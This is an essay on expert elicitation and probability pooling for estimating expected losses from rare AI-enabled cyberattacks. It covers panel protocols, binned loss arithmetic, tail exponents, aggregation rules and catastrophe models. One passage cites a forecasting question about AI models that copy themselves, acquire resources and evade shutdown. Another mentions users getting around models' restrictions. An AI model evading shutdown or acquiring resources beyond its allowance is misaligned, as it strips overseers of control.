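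Many participants did use very small numbers, though they disagreed widely. According to Rose Hadshar's summary of the tournament's results on AI, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, while the median AI expert put it at 0.02%, 200 times as high. For extinction by 2100, the medians were 0.38% and 3%, so the experts' figure was only about eight times as high. Expected loss is proportional to probability, so a gap that looks negligible in percentage points can matter a great deal.

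One alternative is to ask experts for powers of ten. *The Improbability Scale* defines an event's score as −log₁₀(p), where p is its probability. A 0.1% chance scores 3 and a 0.01% chance scores 4. Being struck by lightning in a given year scores 5.4, and winning the Powerball jackpot scores 8.1. Rounding to the nearest whole number on this scale changes the probability by a factor of about three at most, whereas rounding to the nearest 0.1% can turn a nonzero probability into zero.

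Overconfidence tends to make the tail too thin, while partition dependence and percentage scales can make it too thick. Morris (2023) explains in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight once someone asks about them. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### Running a panel

In a Delphi panel, experts revise their answers in rounds, after reading one another's anonymous reasons, until the answers settle or the planned rounds end. In Dalkey and Helmer's experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut US munitions output by a given amount. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first, and from 167 to 360 after five questionnaires.

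That agreement is impressive, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, and panels do not always converge. In the 2022 tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spent four months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuasive explanations. The experts' median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The experts' median was therefore still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. Organisers of a Delphi study on trillion-dollar losses should therefore expect a wide range of final answers.

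The Sheffield framework (SHELF) uses a workshop led by a trained facilitator. The experts first read a dossier of evidence and practise on an example. Each then privately writes down a plausible range, a median and quartiles (the values that, with the median, split the range into four equally likely parts). The facilitator fits a curve to each person's answers, shows the curves to the group and leads a discussion of the differences. The group then agrees on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to the discussion. Finally, the facilitator reads back some probabilities from the agreed distribution, and the experts accept or change them.

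Giving experts a dossier of evidence is controversial. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of methods for clinical trials, describes a worry that experts who see past results feel they are taking a test and try to match the evidence. The review still calls training essential, because it prevents misunderstandings and reminds experts of evidence they might overlook. For cyberattacks, a dossier that lists only past losses could push experts' estimates towards zero, so it should also cover near misses and the limits of the record.

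The fitted curve is a more serious problem for rare losses. Suppose a group agrees that next year's median loss is $10 million and that there is a 25% chance of exceeding $100 million. A lognormal curve and a log-logistic curve fit those two points equally well, but the chance of a $1 trillion loss is about 0.04% under the first and 0.4% under the second. The experts have not chosen between the curves, so the choice of software could change the expected loss tenfold. SHELF is suitable for estimating the chance of a trillion-dollar loss only if the facilitator asks about the tail directly.

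The IDEA protocol has four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts study the question and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. They then see one another's anonymous answers and discuss the evidence and any misreadings of the question. Each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically. The experts don't have to agree, which matters for rare losses because one expert may know of a weakness that the others have missed, and a consensus could erase her estimate. How much her estimate affects the final figure depends on the averaging rule.

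Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The analyst writes perhaps ten to twenty questions from the experts' own field, whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. A test for grid engineers might ask about the lengths and repair costs of past outages. Experts answer each question with their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible answers into four ranges. If an expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest range, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

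The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For N test questions, the analyst computes 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ), where sᵢ is the observed share of true values in each part and pᵢ is the expected share, then converts the result into a probability using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. On twenty questions, an expert with 2, 8, 8 and 2 true values in the four parts scores about 0.62, while an overconfident expert with 5 in each part scores about 0.00014. A separate information score is higher for narrower ranges, so that experts can't do well by giving very wide ones. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, but gives zero weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off.

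Cooke's protocol is the only one of the four that tests whether the experts are reliable, but it tests them between the 5% and 95% quantiles. Testing smaller probabilities would take far more questions. Suppose an expert gives 0.1% to events that really have a 1% chance. There is an 82% chance that none of 20 such events would occur, so the test would usually miss the error. With about 300 events, that chance falls to 5%. Test scores are still useful for identifying experts whose ranges are much too narrow, but a good score does not show that an expert can tell 0.1% from 0.01%.

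### Questions that begin with "if"

Surveys about AI often ask how likely Y is if models can do X. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert said 0.3%. The respondents then gave new estimates for thirteen scenarios about AI capabilities. The median expert put the chance at 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

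The increase of 1.2 percentage points is equivalent to 1,200 expected deaths a year if the epidemic kills 100,000 people, the smallest number that counts, or $12 billion a year at $10 million per death. The researchers also asked about safeguards. The median expert's estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase from this AI capability. This format is useful for decisions because it measures the effects of capabilities and safeguards on the same scale.

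Most respondents expected the virology condition to be met after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched a group of top virologists on the test by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then imply a 2028 risk of 1.5% instead of 0.3%. Some of them might object that the test was easier than they had thought, so passing it was less alarming. The survey can't settle this, because it had no question about how their estimates would change if AI passed the test early and the test proved a poor measure of danger.

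A conditional probability also doesn't isolate the effect of the condition. If AI equals the best virologists, it has probably improved at other things too, and the 1.5% includes the risk from those improvements. A survey estimating AI uplift for a cyberattack would have the same problem, so its designers should tell respondents whether to hold other capabilities fixed or assume they advance too.

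Each respondent's answers can be checked against one another with a simple identity:

P(Y) = P(X) × P(Y if X) + P(not X) × P(Y if not X).

Someone who gives a 0.3% chance of an epidemic overall and a 1.5% chance if AI passes the test cannot consistently believe that AI has more than a 20% chance of passing, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. The survey's medians do not have to satisfy this limit, because they may come from different people.

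Nobody can score most conditional forecasts, because the condition either occurs or doesn't, and forecasts for the other case can't be tested. Even when the condition occurs, a year without an epidemic would hardly help show which estimate is better, because it is 98.5% likely under one and 99.7% likely under the other.

Researchers have tried two ways around this. The first is to look for earlier events that would change people's estimates. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned their suggestions into 75 questions about AI-caused extinction. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. This result is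 based on eight people's quick judgments about small probabilities.

An event is informative only if it is reasonably likely to happen. In another of the institute's projects, people sceptical of AI risk put the danger at 0.1%, rising to 1% if an independent evaluator found that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. They gave that finding only about a 1% chance, so by the identity above it accounts for 0.01 percentage points of their original 0.1%.

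The other approach is reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the answers of a group with a good record. Karger described an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public answered forecasting questions that would soon resolve. A third of the participants had no incentive for accuracy, a third earned money for being right, and a third forecast what superforecasters would say. The last two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the first. It is uncertain whether this works for rare catastrophes. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters got higher reciprocal scores than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, but this may only mean that they know one another's views.

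### A procedure for one tail question

The following procedure combines IDEA's private estimates with thresholds, a conditional check and feedback. It would suit a panel of engineers, security specialists and superforecasters.

1. **Fix the question.** State the period, the place, the losses that count and what makes an attack AI-enabled. Ask two outsiders to explain it back, and rewrite anything they misread.

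2. **Train the panel.** Let respondents practise on rare events with known rates, such as deaths from lightning and stings, and show them their errors. Give them a short dossier that includes near misses. Use a few test questions in Cooke's style to find respondents whose ranges are far too narrow.

3. **Collect private answers at thresholds.** Ask for the chance of a loss of at least $1 billion, $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion. Stan Pinsent, a reader who commented on Morris's post, suggested asking first for the order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and then for a more exact figure. Display each answer both as a percentage and as "1 in X", and accept zero only with an explanation.

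4. **Ask the same thing as a chain.** On a separate page, ask how likely a $1 billion loss is to reach $10 billion, and so on up to $1 trillion. Multiply the answers and show respondents any large difference from their threshold answers.

5. **Show the expected loss.** Count each bin at its lowest loss and show how much each one contributes. The engineer would learn that her answers imply at least $264 million a year, of which $100 million comes from her 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss. She should also see that changing that answer to 1 in 2,000 would raise the total to $624 million. Respondents may be tempted to adjust their probabilities until the total looks sensible, so keep the answers from before this step as well.

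6. **Discuss reasons anonymously.** Begin with the highest and lowest estimates for the largest loss. Check first whether those respondents read the question in the same way, and do not ask the panel to agree.

7. **Repeat the questions with the AI condition.** Describe the capability and say what else respondents should hold fixed. Ask how likely the capability is, so that software can compare each person's answers with the identity for conditional probabilities.

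8. **Collect final answers in private.** Publish every individual estimate with its reasons, including the zeros, along with the first-round answers. Other analysts can then combine them by a different rule and see how much the discussion and the feedback changed the result.

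## Computing the expected loss from the bins

Suppose an expert answers a survey about next year's total losses from AI-enabled attacks on US infrastructure. She gives an 80% chance that losses stay below $100 million. She splits the other 20% among five bins, each covering losses ten times as large as the one before. From lowest to highest, the bins get 15%, 4%, 0.85%, 0.13% and 0.02%, and the last covers losses of $1 trillion to $10 trillion.

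To find her expected loss, we choose one loss to represent each bin, multiply it by the bin's probability and add up the results:

expected loss = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ,

where pᵢ is the probability of bin i and rᵢ is the loss that represents it. Halstead and Righetti used this formula in their survey on computer worms, and let respondents change the result if it did not match their beliefs.

The formula is exact when each rᵢ is the average of the losses the expert expects within that bin, but the survey did not ask for those averages. Her 0.02% is equally consistent with believing that a catastrophe would cost barely $1 trillion and believing that it would cost nearly $10 trillion. Setting each rᵢ to the lower edge of its bin gives the smallest expected loss consistent with her answers, and setting each to the upper edge gives the largest. The table shows both, along with an intermediate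 choice, the log-uniform mean.

| Loss in the year | Probability | Counted at lower edge | Counted at log-uniform mean | Counted at upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 80% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $100 million–$1 billion | 15% | $15 million | $59 million | $150 million |
| $1–10 billion | 4% | $40 million | $156 million | $400 million |
| $10–100 billion | 0.85% | $85 million | $332 million | $850 million |
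| $100 billion–$1 trillion | 0.13% | $130 million | $508 million | $1.3 billion |
| $1–10 trillion | 0.02% | $200 million | $782 million | $2 billion |
| Total | 100% | $470 million | $1.84 billion | $4.7 billion |

Counting losses under $100 million as zero leaves at most $80 million out of the expected loss. For the other bins, the upper total is ten times the lower one, whichever expert's probabilities are used. Bins with an upper limit only twice the lower would reduce that ratio to two, but it would take 17 of them to cover the same range. People who lean towards giving every bin an equal share would then put even more probability on large losses.

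### Choosing a loss to represent each bin

Economists have the same problem with surveys about inflation. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, people give the probability that inflation over the next year will fall in each of several ranges. *Learning from Survey Density Forecasts* (Almuzara, Crump and colleagues, 2026) shows one respondent whose answers fit any mean from 1.2% to 3.4%. Many researchers would fit a standard curve to the answers and report its mean, which for this person is 2.42%. The paper instead considers every reasonably smooth curve that matches the answers, and finds means between 2.13% and 2.39%. The standard curve's mean is outside that range, even though the curve looks like a sensible summary of the answers.

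We can similarly assume that, within each bin, probability never rises as losses grow. For example, a loss between $9 trillion and $10 trillion would be no more likely than one between $1 trillion and $2 trillion. The average loss in a bin then can't be above its midpoint, so the upper limit on our expert's expected loss falls from $4.7 billion to about $2.6 billion.

An analyst who needs a single figure usually picks one of three values. For a bin that runs from a to 10a, they are:

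| Representative loss | Value | In the $1–10 trillion bin | The expert's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric midpoint | 3.16a | $3.16 trillion | $1.49 billion |
| Log-uniform mean | 3.91a | $3.91 trillion | $1.84 billion |
| Arithmetic midpoint | 5.5a | $5.5 trillion | $2.59 billion |

The arithmetic midpoint, the average of a bin's two edges, is the oldest method and works well for narrow bins. Von Hippel, Scarpino and Holas (2014), in *Robust estimation of inequality from binned incomes*, cite a guideline that bins should be roughly equal in width and narrower than about 1.6 standard deviations. Our expert's top bin is more than 100 standard deviations wide. *Estimation with Binned Data* (2012) also warns that the cases in a wide bin may not centre on its midpoint. The midpoint would typically be right here only if losses were as likely in the top trillion dollars of the bin as in the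 bottom trillion, which is hard to believe when the expert's probabilities fall so steeply from one bin to the next.

The geometric midpoint of a bin, √(a × 10a), is halfway along the bin on a logarithmic scale, but it can be lower than the average loss in dollars. For a bin from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, the midpoint is about $3.16 trillion. If half the losses are above that value and half are below, the losses above can be much further from it, which pulls the average up.

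The log-uniform mean allows for this. Under a log-uniform distribution, ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio are equally likely, so a loss is as likely to be between $1 trillion and $2 trillion as between $2 trillion and $4 trillion. For a bin from a to 10a, the probability density at a loss x is 1/(x ln 10). To get the mean, we multiply the density by x, which leaves the constant 1/ln 10, and integrate over the bin. The result is 9a/ln 10, or about 3.91a.

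The highest total in this table is 1.74 times the lowest. Changing the top bin's probability can easily change the total by more. If the expert raised it from 0.02% to 0.1% and lowered the lowest bin's probability by the same amount, her total with log-uniform means would rise from $1.84 billion to about $5.0 billion, and the top bin's share would rise from 43% to 79%. That is a change of only 0.08 percentage points, the same as rounding up to the nearest 0.1%.

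### The tail exponent

Each bin in the table adds more to the total than the one before, even though its probability is lower. This pattern doesn't depend on the choice of representative loss, but it does depend on how fast the probability falls from one bin to the next.

Suppose that the exceedance probability of a loss x follows a power law,

P(loss ≥ x) = C × x^(−α),

where C is a constant and α is the tail exponent. The probability of a bin from a to 10a is the difference between the exceedance probabilities at its two edges, C × a^(−α) × (1 − 10^(−α)). For the next bin up, we replace a with 10a, which multiplies the probability by 10^(−α). The representative loss is ten times as large. The contribution to the expected loss therefore changes by a factor of

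10 × 10^(−α) = 10^(1−α).

With an exponent of 2, each bin adds a tenth as much to the expected loss as the one below it, so the largest losses contribute little. With an exponent of 1, all bins add the same amount. With an exponent of 0.5, each bin adds about 3.2 times as much as the one below it. The largest bins therefore contribute the most whenever probability falls less than tenfold for each tenfold rise in losses.

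Our expert's exceedance probabilities are 20% for $100 million, 5% for $1 billion, 1% for $10 billion, 0.15% for $100 billion and 0.02% for $1 trillion. They fall by factors of 4, 5, 6.7 and 7.5. The exponent for each step is the base-ten logarithm of the factor, so it rises from 0.60 to 0.88. Her tail gets thinner as losses grow, but the top bin still contributes the most to the expected loss. It would stop doing so only if she gave it less than 0.013%, a tenth of the probability she gave the bin below.

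Few people could say from intuition whether their exponent is 0.9, which means that probability falls by a factor of 7.9 per step, or 1.1, which means that it falls by a factor of 12.6. But the largest losses dominate the expected loss if the exponent is 0.9 and not if it is 1.1. Analysts can estimate the exponent from historical cyber losses, but only for the sizes of loss that have already occurred.

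The exponent also helps find odd answers. When the expert raises her top bin to 0.1%, the chance of at least $100 billion becomes 0.23%, and the exponent for the last step drops from 0.88 to 0.36. After thinning steadily, her tail suddenly becomes much thicker. She may have a reason, such as a belief that any attack large enough to cost $100 billion would probably spread from the power grid to water and fuel. If she has none, rounding is a more likely explanation, and the interviewer should ask her again.

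If probability falls from one bin to the next, it presumably also falls within each bin, and the exponent tells us by how much. For a power law, the average loss between a and 10a is

a × α/(1 − α) × (10^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − 10^(−α)).

With α = 0.5 this is the geometric midpoint, 3.16a. As α approaches zero it approaches the log-uniform mean, and at α = 1, where the formula needs a limit, it is 2.56a. Using the expert's exponent for each bin, and 0.88 for the top one, lowers her total from $1.84 billion to about $1.3 billion. The lower figure is arguably the better estimate, because it uses more of what she told us. The log-uniform mean is easier to explain, and it errs on the high side for anyone whose probabilities fall steadily.

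### When the top bin has no upper limit

The upper limit depends on the top bin ending at $10 trillion. If the survey had labelled that bin "$1 trillion or more", the expert's answers would still give a lower limit of $470 million but no upper limit. Her 0.02% would be consistent with an average loss in that bin of $2 trillion, $200 trillion or any larger sum.

Open-ended bins are a problem even for US inflation, which is rarely extreme. Of the 140,942 survey responses that Almuzara and colleagues analysed, 65,423 assign some probability to an open-ended bin, and without further assumptions none of those responses gives a finite range for the average. The researchers solve this by limiting how much probability can lie far out in the tails. They chose the limits so that inflation or deflation of 38% would be extremely unlikely. Economists can defend that choice from long experience with inflation,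 but there is no comparable experience with trillion-dollar cyberattacks.

Income researchers also have open top bins, such as "$200,000 and over", and usually assume that incomes in the bin follow a Pareto distribution, which is the power law from the previous section. If the bin starts at a, its mean is a × α/(α − 1), provided that α is above 1. They estimate α from the top two bins. In our notation,

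α = ln(probability of reaching the top two bins ÷ probability of reaching the top bin) ÷ ln(lower edge of the top bin ÷ lower edge of the bin below).

For our expert, this is ln(0.15/0.02) ÷ ln 10, or 0.88. Since 0.88 is below 1, the Pareto distribution has an infinite mean, so her expected loss is infinite.

Even an exponent slightly above 1 gives absurd results. Suppose the expert keeps her 0.15% chance of losing at least $100 billion but gives the top bin a probability of only 0.012%. The exponent becomes 1.10, and the average loss in the top bin is about $11 trillion. Raising that probability by two chances in 100,000, to 0.014%, lowers the exponent to 1.03 and triples the average to about $34 trillion, more than the US produces in a year.

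Von Hippel and colleagues found the same instability in small samples of incomes, and suggest replacing the top bin's mean with a less sensitive statistic. For an exponent of 0.88, the Pareto median is 2.2 times the bin's lower edge, the geometric mean is 3.1 times and the harmonic mean is 2.1 times. Analysts can also set a minimum for the exponent. The researchers' software uses the harmonic mean and a minimum exponent of 1 by default, which would give our expert's top bin a value of $2 trillion.

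These substitutes make sense for incomes, where an exponent below 1 is usually an artifact of sampling few households. For catastrophic losses, the expert may believe the tail is that thick. A median or harmonic mean then gives a finite answer by leaving out the losses that make the average large. Either can reasonably be used to compare experts, but not to estimate the expected loss.

*Better estimates from binned income data* (2017) describes another method from income research. Researchers who know a county's average income can subtract the lower bins' contribution to work out the top bin's mean. Nobody knows the true average loss from cyberattacks, but we can ask the expert for her own estimate. Suppose she thinks $1.2 billion is closer to her view than $1.84 billion. The four middle bins already contribute $1.06 billion, which leaves about $145 million for the top bin. Dividing that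 by the top bin's probability of 0.02% gives an average loss of about $0.72 trillion, which is impossible because it is below the bin's lower edge. The same problem occurs in about 4% of US counties. Here it would mean that the expert should lower one of her probabilities, accept a higher total, or explain that she expects losses near the bottom of each bin.

A cap is the simplest remedy. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) describes two versions, one that cuts the distribution off at some level and one that tapers it by attaching a tail that falls off faster. The choice of level still matters when the exponent is below 1. If our expert's exponent of 0.88 holds up to the cap, the average loss in the top bin is $1.7 trillion with a cap of $3 trillion, $2.7 trillion with a cap of $10 trillion, and $5.5 trillion with a cap of $100 trillion.

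The cap should therefore come from the definition of the loss, and it will be higher if the loss includes a monetary value for deaths as well as lost output. The organisers should state the cap in the question so that the expert knows what her 0.02% covers. An analyst who adds the cap afterwards attributes to the expert a belief she may not hold.

Infinite means matter in practice, because some real data look as if they came from distributions that have them. In the examples that *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* reviews, infinite-mean distributions fit better overall than finite-mean ones, although no dataset can prove that the mean is infinite. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, warn that familiar results can fail or even reverse in such cases. One is the law of large numbers, which normally guarantees that an average settles down as data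 accumulate. With an exponent below 1 and no cap, simulating more years doesn't make the average settle, because sooner or later one year contains a loss larger than all the earlier losses combined.

### Combining ten experts

So far we have had one expert. A survey has many, and they can disagree about the top bin by factors of hundreds.

Suppose nine experts assign a probability of 0.01% to losses of $1 trillion to $10 trillion, and a tenth assigns 5%. We use the log-uniform mean, $3.91 trillion, as the size of a loss in this bin. The bin then adds about $20 billion to the expected loss if we use the mean of the ten probabilities (0.509%), or about $0.4 billion if we use the median (0.01%).

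Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 5% is odds of 1 to 19. To combine ten answers, we multiply their odds, take the tenth root and convert the result back to a probability. Here that probability is 0.019%, which adds about $0.7 billion to the expected loss.

So the same ten answers can give totals that differ by a factor of 50. The next table shows how each total changes if one person gives a different answer.

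| Rule | Original answers | The tenth expert says 0.5% instead of 5% | One of the nine says 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $19.9 billion | $2.3 billion | $19.9 billion |
| Median | $0.39 billion | $0.39 billion | $0.39 billion |
| Geometric mean of odds | $0.73 billion | $0.58 billion | $0.23 billion |

The mean depends almost entirely on the tenth expert, who supplies 98% of the pooled probability, so it would barely change if the other nine answered zero instead of 0.01%. With the geometric mean of odds, a single extremely low answer cuts the total by two-thirds, and an answer of exactly zero would reduce it to zero. The median does not change in either case, which helps if the unusual answers are mistakes but is a problem if one of them is the only well-informed answer on the panel.

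### Medians of bins and medians of totals

Survey reports often give the median answer for each bin, but these medians may not form a valid set of probabilities to use in the formula. The following example has three experts and, for simplicity, counts losses under $100 billion as zero.

| | Under $100 billion | $100 billion–$1 trillion | $1–10 trillion | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 99% | 1% | 0% | $3.9 billion |
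| Expert B | 99.9% | 0% | 0.1% | $3.9 billion |
| Expert C | 100% | 0% | 0% | $0 |
| Median | 99.9% | 0% | 0% | $3.9 billion |
| Mean | 99.63% | 0.33% | 0.03% | $2.6 billion |

The medians of the three bins add up to 99.9%, and the missing 0.1% is as large as any probability that B gave to a catastrophe. If we put the medians into the formula, the expected loss is zero, even after we rescale them to add up to 100%. Yet the median of the three experts' expected losses is $3.9 billion, because two of them agree on the size of the risk and disagree only about which bin it belongs in.

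A better way to use medians is to take one for each exceedance probability instead of one for each bin. The three experts give 1%, 0.1% and 0% for a loss of at least $100 billion, so the median is 0.1%. For $1 trillion they give 0%, 0.1% and 0%, so the median is zero. No expert's probabilities rise as the threshold rises, so the medians can't either, and the bins we get by subtracting them always add up to 100%. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) reports another advantage, that medians of the experts' quantiles give the same combined distribution. In this example, the expected loss from these medians is $0.39 billion.

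The three median-based figures (zero, $0.39 billion and $3.9 billion) are all computed correctly, but they measure different things. The median of the experts' totals is the loss a typical respondent expects. It doesn't come from any single set of bin probabilities, so we can't use it to work out how much of the risk is in the top bin. A survey report should therefore specify which median it uses.

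The mean has none of these problems. If each expert's probabilities add up to 100%, the averaged probabilities do too. The expected loss computed from them equals the average of the experts' expected losses.

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, reports that averaging quantiles instead of probabilities also preserves the mean but usually gives a narrower distribution. In the example with ten experts, suppose that they all expect no loss outside the top bin. Averaging their probabilities gives a 0.5% chance of losing trillions. Averaging their quantiles divides the tenth expert's losses by ten, because the other nine put zero at the same quantiles, and gives roughly a 5% chance of losing between $100 billion and $1 trillion. The expected loss is still about $20 billion, but none of the ten experts forecast a loss in that range. The method is therefore unsuitable for estimating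 the chance of a trillion-dollar loss as well as the average.

The geometric mean of odds has the same problem with bins as the median. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay in favour of the arithmetic mean, gives an example with three possible outcomes, one of which must happen. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives 32.5% for every outcome, so the probabilities sum to less than 100%. Rescaling them gives one-third each, the obvious answer by symmetry, but then the probability of an outcome depends on whether the survey also asked about the others. A commenter defends the method by saying that one should "just" normalise, but this does not remove the dependence. For tail losses, splitting a bin in two could change the pooled probability of a catastrophe even if no expert changed their mind.

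### Choosing a pooling rule

No pooling rule can be right for every panel of experts, because the correct probability depends on how the experts arrived at their numbers. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out the conditions under which various rules give exactly the right probability.

Averaging is right when the experts describe alternative cases and only one of them applies. Suppose the nine experts assume that the grid's safety systems would contain any attack, while the tenth assumes that attackers could get around them. If we trust all ten equally, the probability of a catastrophe is the plain average of their estimates, 0.509%. If we trust some experts more, it is a weighted average.

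The geometric mean of odds is right when the experts are restating the same evidence, among other cases. The second report then adds nothing new, so the combined answer shouldn't be more confident than the individual ones. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets the method as averaging the experts' evidence, which is appealing when they have read the same dossier and weigh it slightly differently.

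When experts have independent evidence, the right estimate can lie outside the range of their answers. Suppose two specialists both start from a 0.01% chance of a catastrophe. One studies the power grid and the other studies the attackers, and each finds something that raises their estimate to 0.1%. Each finding multiplies the odds by about ten, so if the findings are independent, together they multiply the odds by about a hundred. The combined estimate should then be about 1%, but the mean, median and geometric mean of the specialists' answers are all 0.1%. Fully independent evidence is probably rare among people who read the same threat reports, but a panel should at least ask its members where their estimates came from.

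Supporters of the geometric mean argue that a very low probability contains information. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) says that logarithmic pooling, the same method extended to several outcomes, "takes experts seriously when they assign low probabilities". A careful forecaster needs good evidence to go from 0.1% to 0.0001%, but the arithmetic mean treats the two answers as almost the same. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), which combines forecasts from language models, notes that logarithmic pooling emphasises consensus and is sensitive to probabilities near zero, whereas the arithmetic mean tends to preserve disagreement. This sensitivity is useful if people who write "0.0001%" have evidence for a number that low, but the answers people give on different probability scales suggest that many do not.

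A reader's comment on *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example of how the mean can fail badly. Nine people say that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket an excellent investment. In reply, another reader imagines a question about the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine people work out how rarely the sequence would occur by chance and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. This tenth person is the only competent forecaster of the group, although the ten forecasts are the same as in the lottery example, where the tenth person is foolish.

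Forecasting tournaments provide some evidence about which rule is more accurate. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which forecasters' scores improved when researchers averaged the log-odds and then multiplied the result by a number above 1. This step, called extremizing, corrects for the caution of forecasters who each know only part of the evidence. Extremizing would be risky for catastrophes. Multiplying by 1.5 would lower the pooled probability in our example from 0.019% to 0.00026%, and the top bin's contribution from $730 million to $10 million. The method rests on the assumption that experts start at 50% and don't move far enough from it, which makes little sense for an event that everyone considered unlikely before looking at any evidence.

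Tournament scores also can't distinguish between rules at these probabilities. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If there is no catastrophe, the arithmetic mean scores 0.000026 and the geometric mean of odds scores 0.00000004. That difference would be too small to notice among the errors on ordinary questions, although the two rules' expected losses differ by more than $19 billion a year. Tammet and colleagues similarly note that, for yes-or-no decisions, rules that give quite different probabilities often fall on the same side of 50%, so checking only whether the forecast was right hides the difference.

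Another objection to the arithmetic mean is that it spreads probability too widely. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that if each expert's range is about as wide as it should be, averaging their distributions makes the panel appear less certain than it could be, but that the average can be useful when the experts are overconfident. Experts may well be overconfident about rare losses, as the Harvard students were when they set their ranges.

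On balance, the arithmetic mean is the better starting point for an expected loss. When people differ by a factor of 500 after reading the same dossier, they probably have different ideas of how an attack would unfold, rather than slightly different weightings of the same evidence, and averaging is correct in that case. The mean also keeps the bins consistent. But it treats every respondent as equally likely to be right, which is a strong assumption when one answer produces 98% of the result. Before using the mean, the organisers should ask the tenth expert whether 5% was a typing error, whether it covered one year or several, and what attack the expert had in mind.

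If the answer holds up under those questions, the analyst can choose a weight and state it openly. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that the tenth expert is right and a 99% chance that the other nine are, the probability of a catastrophe is 1% of 5% plus 99% of 0.01%, or about 0.06%. The top bin then adds $2.3 billion to the expected loss, which is far below the $20 billion from equal weights but still six times the figure from the median. The tenth expert's answer would at least double the median's figure unless she set the weight below about 0.2%.

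## Building the estimate from catastrophe scenarios

An analyst can also estimate expected loss from particular attacks instead of from bins. She lists the events that could cause serious damage, estimates how often each would occur and what it would cost, and adds up the expected losses. Anyone who doubts the total can dispute the estimates for the event that contributes most to it. Insurers estimate losses from storms and earthquakes this way, and nuclear engineers use a related method for reactor accidents. Both methods are harder to apply to attackers, because attackers choose their targets and change their plans.

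### How a catastrophe model works

A catastrophe model has four parts. The event catalogue lists possible disasters and the yearly frequency of each. The exposure module records the assets those disasters could damage, the vulnerability module estimates how badly each event would damage them, and the financial module converts the damage into financial losses.

Suppose the catalogue includes an attack on the power grid with a yearly probability of 0.2%. The exposure module puts 80 million people in the affected area, and the vulnerability module estimates that they lose power for an average of seven days. The financial module values each person-day at $143, the figure implied by van der Merwe's $100 billion scenario, so the loss is about $80 billion. An insurer would count only the part it has to pay. In the process described in Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology*, an insurer enters the terms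 of every policy it has sold, along with each building's location, age, construction and replacement cost. The model then runs every event in the catalogue against all the policies.

The result is an event loss table. Real ones have thousands of rows, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Event | Yearly probability | Loss | Contribution to the average annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local disruption | 2% | $5 billion | $100 million |
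| Regional blackout | 0.2% | $80 billion | $160 million |
| National catastrophe | 0.01% | $1 trillion | $100 million |
| All events | | | $360 million |

To get exceedance probabilities from the table, we assume that the events are independent and that each happens at most once a year. In the table, an event that causes at least $80 billion in losses is either a regional blackout or a national catastrophe. The chance of at least one of them in a given year is 1 − 0.998 × 0.9999, or about 0.21%, a return period of about 476 years. The same calculation gives return periods of about 45 years for $5 billion and 10,000 years for $1 trillion.

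These return periods are for the largest single event in a year. *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2021) calls the corresponding curve the occurrence exceedance probability. The curve for the year's total loss is slightly higher because smaller events can add up. There is a 0.004% chance that a local disruption and a regional blackout happen in the same year, costing $85 billion together. The total therefore reaches $85 billion about once in 7,100 years, while a single event does so once in 10,000 years.

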